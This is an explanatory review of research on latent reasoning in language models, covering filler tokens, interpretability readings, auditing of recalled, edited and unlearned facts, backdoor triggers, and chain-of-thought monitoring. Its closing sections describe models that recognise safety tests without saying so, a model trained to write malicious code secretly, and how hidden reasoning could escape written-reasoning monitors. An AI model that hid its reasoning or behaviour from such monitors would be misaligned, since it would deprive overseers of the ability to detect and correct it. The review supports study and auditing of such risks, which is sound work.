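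A small four-layer transformer, trained from scratch, reached 100% on 3SUM with dots. Without them it failed on longer lists, even after five times as many training steps. But it learned to use the dots only when its training data also included written solutions made of independent steps. Training on solutions in which one step depended on the result of another did not work.

London and Kanade (2025), in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, prove that filler tokens enlarge the set of functions a transformer of fixed depth can compute. But Pfau and colleagues explain that a polynomial number of filler tokens cannot take a transformer outside TC⁰, roughly the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve. Written reasoning can do so if it is long enough.

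The limit may be tighter for some problems, such as parity, which is deciding whether a string contains an odd number of ones. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) proves that an idealised transformer would need more than a polynomial number of dots to solve parity, but only a linear number of written steps. In London and Kanade's experiments, however, two-layer transformers learned parity with filler. The idealised model's attention picks out one position at a time, whereas real attention can average over many, which makes counting easier.

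### From no benefit to some benefit

The first tests on large models found no benefit from tokens without content. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* replaced a 175-billion-parameter model's reasoning with rows of dots, up to the length of its longest real chain of thought. Accuracy did not rise on any of eight multiple-choice tasks, and it dropped slightly on some. *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens* (Sachan, 2023) also found no benefit for GPT-3, GPT-3.5 or Claude 2.

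Goyal and colleagues suspected that these models had never learned to use the extra positions. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on text with a special pause token inserted at random, then fine-tuned it with pauses before each answer. It beat a standard model on eight of nine tasks. The gain was 18 percentage points on SQuAD, where the answer is in a supplied passage, but only one point on school maths problems. The model also did better on two sets of questions that test recall from the weights. Adding pauses only during fine-tuning gave mixed results, and adding dots to the standard model's input at test time gave no gains.

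More recent large models benefit without any such training. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on competition maths problems from 45% to 51% by adding the numbers 1 to 300 after each one. Repeating the problem had the same effect. Claude 3 Opus was the earliest model with a measurable benefit, so the ability was present well before anyone reported it.

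The benefit depends on the model and the task. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 13 models with and without counting to 100. Four of them scored as follows:

| Model | Arithmetic | Four-digit multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% → 57.0% | 71.8% → 81.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% → 61.7% | 96.0% → 97.0% |
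| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% → 32.7% | 70.6% → 77.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% → 9.7% | 69.6% → 69.2% |

The largest gain, 30 points for Claude Opus 4.6 on arithmetic, is unreliable. The model often reasoned in words despite instructions not to, and the researchers discarded those replies. It did this more often on harder problems, so the problems that remained were probably easier.

Filler can also hurt performance. On Greenblatt's arithmetic problems, it cut Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 53.2% to 31.8%, although repeating the problem raised it to 68.3%.

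A gain from filler doesn't prove that the model worked on the question at the filler positions. When Qwen3-235B multiplied numbers without worked examples in its prompt, counting as filler raised its accuracy from 57.3% to 60.9%. Baherwani and colleagues then stopped the filler positions from attending to anything before them, including the question, and accuracy was still 60.7%. Filler may have helped here by changing where the answer sat in the text or how attention was distributed. Researchers have to examine a model's internals to find out whether it computes something useful over filler.

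### Following the question through the dots

Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, did this with two large open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. They used four kinds of task and put filler between the question and the answer:

| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-fact addition | Mozart's age at death plus 93 | 54% → 72% | – |
| Two-fact addition | Atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
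| Letter position | Last letter of the capital of Haryana | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| Equations | One variable defined in terms of another | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

Kimi K2 was tested on an easier version of the equations, so its scores on them aren't comparable with DeepSeek's. Kimi K2.5, a later model trained to reason, also gained on two-fact addition and equations. Qwen 3 480B, which is of similar size, improved only from 43% to 47% on letter position and not at all on addition.

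Dots, numbers in order and the alphabet worked about equally well as filler. Filler placed before the question did not help, as expected if the useful computation at those positions depends on the question. For one-fact addition, the researchers kept only facts that the model could usually state when asked for them alone. The 18-point gain is therefore better evidence that filler helps a model use a fact than that it helps the model recall one.

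Attention relayed information from the question to the filler, and from the filler to the answer. Without filler, the answer position in DeepSeek V3 directed as much as 15.8% of its attention to the question, at layer 40. With filler, this share fell to 3–4%, while 13% went to the filler when there were ten dots and 18% when there were 100. The filler positions attended to the question and to earlier filler.

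Attention to a position doesn't prove that its content matters, so Brauer and colleagues transplanted that content from one run to another. At each position, the model stores vectors called keys and values, which later positions read. The researchers replaced these vectors only at the filler positions. For example, the first question in the table adds 93 to Mozart's age at death, 35, so the answer is 128. If the transplanted vectors come from a question that adds 93 to silicon's atomic number, 14, the answer 107 should become more likely.

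With 100 dots, the transplant typically raised the other question's answer from 96th to 11th place among the possible next tokens, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. At the answer position, the model could still attend to the original question in the prompt, which may be why complete swaps were rare. Transplants in the equations task had a similar effect on rank, but the model gave the other answer only 6.4% of the time.

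In two-fact addition, the researchers could also move one number without the other. DeepSeek V3 mostly represented the first number early in the filler and the second number later. In one test, transplanting all 53 filler positions moved the other question's answer up 70 places. Transplanting just the 12 positions where the first number was readable moved it up 65 places, while transplanting the other 41 moved it up only 12. This is strong evidence that the model used the numbers where the researchers found them.

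### Wide computation in the equations task

One of the equations problems requires the model to read 50 in the prompt, double it to 100, subtract 21 to get 79 for the variable in the question, double that to 158, and subtract 29 to get 129. Without filler, DeepSeek V3 formed such values at the answer position, with earlier steps in lower layers and later steps in higher ones. With 25 filler dots, the values appeared in the same order of layers but were spread over the dots. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each value appeared just before the position where the model wrote it.

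This fits the account of filler as extra width. The model seems to spread its usual single-pass computation over more positions instead of writing an invisible chain of thought. Brauer and colleagues base the comparison on a visual summary of one task, so it doesn't show that the two processes always differ this way.

### Recovering values without knowing them in advance

The researchers knew which numbers to look for, but an auditor often won't know this. An earlier LessWrong post, *understanding hidden computations in chain of thought*, used 3SUM to test whether anyone could decode reasoning hidden behind dots. Brauer and colleagues developed a method for large models that needs neither correct answers nor training.

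They apply the logit lens at every filler position in the upper half of the layers. For question e, this gives each token w a probability Pₑ(w | ℓ, p) at layer ℓ and position p. They subtract the average probability over all questions, P̄(w | ℓ, p), to remove tokens that appear whatever the question is, and add up the strongest results:

score(w) = Σ [Pₑ(w | ℓ, p) − P̄(w | ℓ, p)]

Another language model, the judge, receives the 50 tokens with the highest scores, without the question or the answer, and guesses what the first model was working on. One list began with the Chinese word for boron, followed by "Neptune", "filler" and "93", with "5" in sixth place. The atomic numbers of boron and neptunium are 5 and 93.

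The table shows how often the method recovered the intermediate value when the model's final answer was correct. For two-fact addition, it had to recover both numbers.

| Task and model | Among the top two tokens | Among the judge's top two guesses |
|---|---|---|
| One-fact addition, DeepSeek V3 | 84.8% | 94.3% |
| Two-fact addition, DeepSeek V3 | 35.2% | 82.3% |
| Two-fact addition, Kimi K2 | 74.1% | 90.0% |
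| Letter position, DeepSeek V3 | 66.9% | 92.7% |
| Letter position, Kimi K2 | 62.4% | 90.2% |
| Equations, DeepSeek V3 | 82.1% | 82.6% |

The first column counts only numbers in the numerical tasks and only words in the letter task. The judge was Claude Sonnet 4.6, the better of the two judges the researchers tried. When they gave a judge the list from a different question, it almost never found the right value.

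The judge's scores overstate how often the recalled numbers themselves are readable. For two-fact addition in DeepSeek V3, the judge's score fell from 82.3% to 36.4% when the researchers removed all words from the lists, and to 39.2% when they kept the words but replaced the two correct numbers with random ones. They conclude that the judge chooses among candidates in the list and doesn't generate its own. But in that 39.2% of cases, it must have inferred the missing numbers from other clues, such as the names of the elements. The question contains those names, so finding "boron" at a filler position shows only that the model has read the question. Finding "5" is evidence that it has recalled the atomic number, so the first column is the safer measure of recall.

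### When the facts are present and the sum is missing

The same readings can help explain a wrong answer. Suppose a model says that the atomic numbers of boron and neptunium add up to 97. It may have recalled one of them incorrectly, or it may have recalled 5 and 93 and failed to add them. Brauer and colleagues compared right and wrong answers to two-fact questions with ten dots:

| Model and answer | Both numbers among the top two | Correct sum among the top two |
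|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3, right | 34.0% | 21.7% |
| DeepSeek V3, wrong | 55.4% | 2.0% |
| Kimi K2, right | 72.4% | 11.2% |
| Kimi K2, wrong | 81.8% | 0.7% |

When the models were wrong, both numbers were even easier to find, because the sum did not displace either of them from the top two places. The researchers conclude that the models usually recalled both facts but failed to combine them.

The atomic numbers, 5 and 93, are more informative than their sum. A model that is about to give a wrong total is unlikely to represent the right one strongly, so the sum's absence is weak evidence. But 5 and 93 aren't in the question, so the model must have got them from its weights. If both appear, a wrong total isn't evidence that the model doesn't know the atomic numbers. They were the top two in only 55.4% of DeepSeek V3's wrong answers, though, so this may not apply to every error.

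Capitals were an exception. The capital's name was among the top two words 58.3% of the time when DeepSeek V3 gave the right letter and 47.9% of the time when it gave the wrong one. For Kimi K2, the shares were 57.5% and 41.6%. So in some of these errors, the model seems not to have come up with the capital, though the readings can't show whether it lacked the fact or failed to recall it. When the capital did appear, the model probably went wrong in picking out the letter.

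### Values the method can read

All four tasks have intermediate values that are easy to name, such as a number, a city or an element, and the researchers knew the correct values. A model's plan or its uncertainty between several answers might not correspond to any single word. The method would also miss information that the logit lens can't convert into vocabulary scores. On two-fact addition, the Jacobian lens found each value most clearly at the same layer and position as the logit lens, with accuracy within two percentage points.

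Most of the internal analyses used copies of the models with weights stored at lower precision. The judge's results for two-fact addition were similar on a higher-precision copy of DeepSeek V3.

The method needs the model's internal vectors, so outsiders can't use it to check whether Gemini 3 Pro's gain from filler on three-hop questions came from recalling the bridge entities at the filler positions.

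## Auditing what a model knows

Most people who test a model can't read its internal vectors. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) reports that outside auditors of unreleased models can generally only send text and sample replies. Audits therefore depend mostly on questions, and the answers vary with the direction of the question, the part of the fact it asks for and what the model writes first. An auditor should ask about each fact in several ways and report the results separately, because a pass means something different on each test.

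### The procedure

Before asking anything, the auditor writes down the fact, several wordings of each question and every acceptable answer, as in the two-direction test. The auditor also fixes the number of samples, the temperature and the pass mark in advance, so that the results can't influence these choices. The tests then run in separate conversations:

| Test | What a pass supports | What a failure supports |
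|---|---|---|
| Direct question | The model can get from the subject to the object, unless the answer is easy to guess | It doesn't recall the object this way, but may still encode the fact |
| Reverse question | It can get from the object to the subject | The reverse entry may be missing or out of reach |
| Question about one part of the fact | It can reach that part without reciting the rest | It may still recall the part within the whole |
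| Same questions with chain of thought | It can produce the fact, by recall or by inference | It didn't find the fact this way, or reasoned itself out of a right answer |
| Source text up to the answer | Its weights hold the fact, unless the text gives it away | Weak evidence that the fact is missing |
| List of options | It can tell the answer from these alternatives | It can't match this question to this list, but may still answer an open question |
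| Two-hop question without written steps | It can use the fact as a step, if no shortcut exists | Either fact, or the link between them, may have failed |
| Reading or changing internal vectors | The information is present, and the model uses it if changing it changes the answer as predicted | The method may not be able to read it |

A pass with chain of thought is the hardest result to interpret, because the model may have inferred the answer from other facts rather than recalled it. Calderon and colleagues also tested whether thinking only makes the answers more varied, which would raise the chance that at least one is right. They found that, in models with a trained thinking mode, thinking raised the share of correct answers to each question. This suggests better recall, though it can't rule out inference for any particular fact.

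Cost is a modest obstacle. They put the price of running all their tests on a leading model at about $500 for 2,150 facts. An auditor could spend less by drawing fewer samples or leaving out the multiple-choice questions.

### Counting 1,000 facts

Suppose an auditor tests 1,000 facts on a model with the rates that Calderon and colleagues measured for GPT-5. The number of facts it seems to know depends on the route:

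| Route | Facts counted as known |
|---|---|
| Two-hop questions, no written steps (assumed rate) | 308 |
| Direct and reverse questions, no chain of thought | 616 |
| Reverse questions only, no chain of thought | 705 |
| Direct questions only, no chain of thought | 790 |
| Direct and reverse questions, with or without chain of thought | 839 |
| Either direction, no chain of thought | 879 |
| Source text supplied up to the answer | 953 |

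The model encodes 953 of the facts. It passes both direct questions for 790 of these (82.9%) and both reverse questions for 705 (74%). It passes all four for 616, so it passes in at least one direction for 790 + 705 − 616 = 879. Chain of thought adds 215 encoded facts and 8 that the model apparently infers, which raises the 616 to 839. The two-hop count assumes that the model can use half of the 616 facts in a chain. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) reports about the same rate for three much smaller models chaining facts they already had.

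With 1,000 facts, sampling error is about three percentage points either way, too little to explain the 34-point gap between 616 and 953. With 100 facts, it would be about ten points. Whether the auditor allows thinking matters more when the facts are obscure. Thinking raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20.1 points for facts from the least visited Wikipedia pages and by 11.3 points for those from the most visited.

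A company that wants quick answers from the model without a search should use the count of 616, or 790 if its staff will ask only direct questions. Someone checking whether the weights contain private information should start from 953, though the true count may be higher.

Multiple-choice questions can push the count too high. Suppose a weaker model recognises 200 of the 1,000 facts and guesses among four options for the rest. It gets another 200 right by luck and scores 400. The usual correction for guessing, where s is the share of correct answers, is

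(s − 0.25) / 0.75

which gives 0.2, the true share. But if the model can rule out two wrong options whenever it lacks the fact, it scores 600, and the correction gives 467, more than twice the true number.

### What zero correct answers rule out

An auditor may ask a question many times and never get the right answer. If each sample has probability p of being right, the chance that n independent samples all miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

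(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 100 misses, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that p is below about 3%, and after 1,000 misses, below about 0.3%. A rate just under 0.3% would still produce nearly 30 correct answers if users asked the question 10,000 times. After only eight misses, the exact limit is 31%, so the model might still give the right answer almost a third of the time.

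The samples have to be independent. At temperature zero, an auditor learns little more from 100 repetitions than from one. Spreading the samples over many facts doesn't help with any single fact either. If the model misses once on each of 100 facts, the upper limit on its average success rate is about 3%, but the upper limit for each individual fact is still 95%.

More importantly, p is the probability of a correct answer to one question, asked in one direction, with one prompt and one set of settings. A model that never names the tenth king of Nepal when asked directly might name him almost every time after listing the first nine, so any number of failures on the direct question would put no upper limit on its probability of success after listing.

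In Gekhman and colleagues' hidden-knowledge study, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong on 56% of the questions. That limits the rate of correct direct answers to about 0.3% for each of those questions, yet a probe sometimes ranked the right answer first. More samples would probably not have helped much. For questions about authors put to Mistral 7B, the last 200 of the 1,000 answers added only 0.003 to the total probability covered by the sampled answers. An auditor who can draw 1,000 samples will usually learn more from 100 on each of ten routes to the fact than from all 1,000 on one.

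If a model gives no correct answer in 100 direct attempts, the report should state that result and the temperature used. Those attempts can't support the much stronger claim that the model doesn't know the fact.

### A trigger the model cannot name

The direction in which a model learned an association can block an audit altogether when the missing fact is about the model itself. A backdoor is a behaviour that training has tied to a trigger, such as a particular word in the prompt. The model behaves normally until the trigger appears, so ordinary tests seldom reveal the backdoor. Asking the model for its trigger can also fail, because the model was trained to produce the behaviour when given the trigger, not to name the trigger when given the behaviour.

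Betley and colleagues encountered this problem in *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025). Their models could sometimes report that they had a backdoor but couldn't state the trigger. The remedy was to add reversed examples to the fine-tuning data, each giving a response and asking for the prompt that led to it. According to Shen, Cheng and colleagues in *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025), this worked on Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o.

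Shen and colleagues tried the same remedy on two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. One had learned to comply with harmful requests when it saw a certain word, and the other had learned to write insecure code when the prompt gave a certain year. The researchers asked each model to guess its trigger, up to 200 times for each of 100 prompts. They scored the best guess by dividing the number of words it shared with the trigger by the number of words that appeared in either. After ordinary fine-tuning, both models scored 0. After fine-tuning with reversed examples, they scored only 0.02 and 0.042.

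Shen and colleagues suggest that smaller models reason too poorly to benefit, or that their backdoors were more complex than those of Betley and colleagues. The two studies differ in both respects, so comparing them can't show which explanation is right.

Reversing examples also requires the training data. A developer can reverse an entire fine-tuning set without knowing which examples contain a trigger, but an outside auditor rarely has that set.

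Shen and colleagues got much better guesses by adding reinforcement learning that rewarded guesses that set off the behaviour. This may be a good method for an auditor who only wants to find a backdoor's trigger, but it is less clear that it draws out something the models already knew, because they learn from the reward which guesses work.

If a model denies having a trigger when an auditor asks for one, the auditor should treat the denial as weak evidence that no trigger exists, like any other failure on a reverse question.

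### Checking an edited fact

Developers sometimes edit a model to replace an outdated or false fact. To check the edit, an auditor should ask for the new fact both directly and in reverse, then ask about things that follow from it and about facts that should have stayed the same.

The reverse check often fails. Editing the location of the Space Needle left the reverse statement unchanged, and *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes the same problem in BAKE, a study that tests edits in both directions. *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* (2025) reports an exception in some models trained from scratch on artificial networks of relations. These models developed a particular mathematical structure in their internal vectors, and edits to them carried over to the reverse fact and to other facts that depended on it.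 Models without the structure failed to generalise their edits. It is unclear whether commercial models have a similar structure.

Shi's experiments show that a model can recall an edited fact but often fail to use it when a question requires a further step. Suppose a model is fine-tuned on the fact that a woman is now a citizen of Japan. It answers "Japan" when asked for her citizenship, but may name the leader of her old country when asked who leads the country she is a citizen of. Three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters recalled 97% to 100% of the new facts, but answered only about 30% of two-hop questions correctly when the new fact came first. Before the edits, the same models had answered 51% to 54% of these questions correctly with the original facts.

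The edited fact's position in the chain strongly affects accuracy. When it came last, plain fine-tuning gave 81% to 89% accuracy, because the answer was the name the model had just been trained to output. In one model's test set, 241 of 300 two-hop questions were of this easier kind, so an auditor who reported only the average would make the edits look far more complete than they were.

Shi argues that the models could still reason but had stored the new fact in an unsuitable form. Fine-tuning mostly changes the representation of the model's next output in the layers near the end, while the second lookup reads the country from the middle layers onwards. In Qwen2.5 7B, at the layer where the lookup finishes reading the country, the vector was closer to the new entity than to the old one in only 38% of questions after fine-tuning, up from 23% before.

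To test this explanation, Shi replaced that vector with the one the unedited model forms when it reads the new entity's name in a neutral sentence. On fill-in-the-blank versions of the questions, this raised Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy from 21–28%, depending on the editing method, to about 55%. A training method that pulled the vector towards this form raised accuracy on the two-hop questions to 62–71% across the three models, higher than their accuracy with the original facts. These results support Balesni and colleagues' suspicion that models represent an entity differently as the result of one lookup than as the start of the next, at least for entities the model already knows.

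The depth constraint can cause a similar failure. *CaKE* (2025) explains that if a developer edits only certain layers and the new fact comes second in a chain, the bridge may appear only after those layers, in which case the model uses the old fact.

An edit can also change answers it was not meant to change. Of the questions it had previously answered correctly, Qwen2.5 7B still got 83% of the unrelated ones right after plain fine-tuning, but only 42% of those about the same relation for other subjects. A model that now answers "Japan" to every question about citizenship would pass a test on the edited person alone, so the auditor should also ask about several other people.

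### Checking that a fact is gone

Unlearning is training meant to remove a fact or a body of knowledge from a model. It is harder to verify than an edit because the goal is for the model to fail to recall the knowledge, and failure under one way of eliciting it is little evidence that other ways will fail too.

In *GONE*, Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong (2026) used only direct questions to train models to forget facts, then tested the models with direct, reverse and multi-hop questions. Their score is one minus the overlap between the model's reply and the correct answer, so a score of 1 means no overlap. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training to make the answer less likely, while negative preference optimization treats the answer as one the model should avoid.

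| Model | Direct | Reverse | Multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, before unlearning | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3 8B, negative preference optimization | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.41 |
| Mistral 7B, before unlearning | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.58 |
| Mistral 7B, gradient ascent | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.78 |

After gradient ascent, Mistral answered almost no direct questions correctly but did slightly better than before on reverse questions. If the model stores the two directions of a fact separately, training on one could easily leave the other in place. An audit also needs a score from before the unlearning. Mistral was already failing many of the multi-hop questions, so the 0.78 in that column reflects much less forgetting than it seems to.

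Other combinations did better, such as negative preference optimization on Mistral, which scored 0.73 on reverse questions and nearly 1 on multi-hop ones. A high score can also be misleading, because a model that refuses to state a fact has not necessarily lost it. A method called ICU scored 1.00 on direct questions in Llama 3 8B, but the model refused 72% of the time, and its score on facts it should have kept fell from 0.73 to 0.27.

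Chained questions do not always reveal more of what a model still knows after unlearning than direct questions do. In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a model's original accuracy unlearning removed on single facts and on six kinds of multi-step question. In Llama 3.1 8B, one method removed 59% of accuracy on single facts and 64% on two-fact chains, but only 28% on questions that reason backwards from a false consequence. Gradient ascent on the same model removed 72% on single facts and 83% on chains, so the direct questions revealed more remaining knowledge. A drop in accuracy on multi-step questions may also mean that unlearning damaged the model's reasoning rather than removed the fact.

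Since no type of question is reliably the hardest, it makes sense to judge forgetting by the worst result. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) counts a fact as forgotten only if no direct, reverse or indirect question reveals it. For example, an indirect question for testing whether a model has forgotten how long after liftoff the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart refers to the disaster of January 1986 without naming the shuttle. One success is enough to show that the model still has the fact, as in Calderon and colleagues' test of encoding.

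*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) points out that a model that no longer stores a fact may still be able to infer it from connected facts. This is a failure if the unlearning was meant to keep the information from users. It may be acceptable if the goal was to remove the influence of particular documents and the model correctly inferred the fact from other sources.

An auditor should read a model's chain of thought as well as grade its final answer. Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025) found in *Reasoning Model Unlearning* that a standard unlearning method could make a reasoning model answer questions about hazardous topics as if the knowledge had been erased, while its written reasoning still revealed information. In an 8-billion-parameter model, 19.7% of the reasoning samples contained something relevant. That figure includes samples that only added related facts or ruled out a wrong option, so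 the share that pointed to the right answer must be lower.

Likelihoods and written answers can also disagree. *Mechanism-Guided Selective Unlearning for RLVR-Induced Reasoning* (2026) examined eight problems that a model had stopped solving after unlearning. In all eight, the correct final answer was at least as likely as before, but the solution leading up to it had become less likely. These were reasoning problems, but likelihoods and written answers are both worth measuring for facts too.

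### Too little or too much credit

The tests so far mostly guard against underestimating what a model knows by asking in only one way. A test can also overestimate what the model knows by supplying the knowledge itself. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, argue that evaluations of unlearning make both errors, and that auditors should put as little new information into the model as possible.

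If an auditor briefly retrains a model and a supposedly forgotten fact reappears, the retraining may have helped the model guess it. Researchers demonstrated this problem by fine-tuning a small model on questions about some invented authors. Its accuracy rose on questions about other invented authors, who had never appeared in its training data. The fine-tuning must have taught it patterns that the two sets of questions shared.

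The format of the answer also matters. With one set of optimised prompts, a model that had undergone unlearning scored 53.9% on a biology test when the researchers took its most probable option letter, but only 26.3% when it had to write the answer. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) warns that models can behave quite differently yet choose the same wrong option, and recommends adding open-ended questions.

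Feng and colleagues recommend setting and reporting a budget, measured roughly in bits, for the information a test supplies. The same idea applies to ordinary questions. Picking the right answer from about 1,000 plausible ones takes about 10 bits. If the test lists four options, the model has to supply only 2 of those bits, because the list supplies the other 8. Giving the model the source article or the first token of the answer also supplies information, though the amount is harder to calculate.

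Which error is worse depends on the decision the audit will inform. If a developer says that dangerous or private information is gone, missing a leak is usually worse than a false alarm, so the auditor should try every route to the information, including those with hints, and then retest any success with a prompt that gives less away. If a hospital wants to rely on a model's memory, overstating what the model knows is worse, so the auditor should count only answers to open questions worded as the staff would word them.

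### Relying on written reasoning

Some safety researchers hope to catch dangerous plans by having a person or another model read what a model writes before it acts. Weak latent reasoning would make this monitoring more dependable. If a model can't combine two facts without writing down the intermediate step, it should have even more trouble planning an elaborate deception without leaving a written trace.

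*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues for monitoring a model's chain of thought because models can't succeed at some tasks without thinking out loud. If the most harmful behaviours need that much reasoning, reading the chain of thought could detect them reliably. A monitor can be useful even if the text omits some of what the model computes and shows only part of a plan.

The failures on invented facts support this argument, since several models performed at chance until they could write out the steps. But Balesni and colleagues, who began with the question of monitoring, doubt that two-hop trivia is a good stand-in for dangerous reasoning. Models combine facts given in the prompt far better than facts they have to recall, and a model exploiting a flaw in its training or misleading an evaluator may have most of the relevant facts in its prompt. Or it may represent those facts much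 more strongly than it represents somebody's birthplace.

Newer models can also make more hops without writing out their reasoning. GPT-4 could barely manage two between real facts, while GPT-6 Astra seems to manage four or five. Shi's method more than doubled two-hop accuracy on edited facts without making the models larger, which suggests that some of the weakness comes from how training stores facts and could disappear with a better method. Developers may adopt such methods simply because they make models more useful.

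Readings from inside models give a more direct reason for caution. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that in safety tests of Claude models, the Jacobian lens sometimes showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", even when the model's output didn't mention that it was being tested. These words suggest that the model had recognised the test. Suppressing those representations could bring out hidden malicious behaviour. In a model trained to write malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick". A model may need so little reasoning to recognise a test that it doesn't have to write any of it down.

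The same results suggest that reading a model's internal states could reveal part of what its text leaves out. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) studied models built to reason in vectors instead of words. On maths problems and questions, these models were not necessarily harder to monitor than models that write their reasoning, though this depended on the task and the monitor. Such monitors need access to the vectors, which most outsiders don't have.

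Because latent reasoning is weak, developers can rely somewhat on a model's written reasoning for long tasks whose steps depend on one another and are new to the model. They have much less reason to rely on it when a decision depends on one or two familiar facts. To find out which kind of task they have, developers can give the model a harmless version with the chain of thought turned off, then again with filler in its place. If the model succeeds in either test, a clean chain of thought is poor evidence that it had no hidden plan. If it fails 100 times out of 100, it might still succeed in up to 3% of attempts, which is a lot for an agent that runs thousands of times a day.

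Balesni and colleagues recommend testing a model and its monitor together, with the model attempting a harmful task while the monitor, a second model, reads its chain of thought. This measures how often the monitor catches the attempt, so auditors don't have to infer it from a score on trivia questions.
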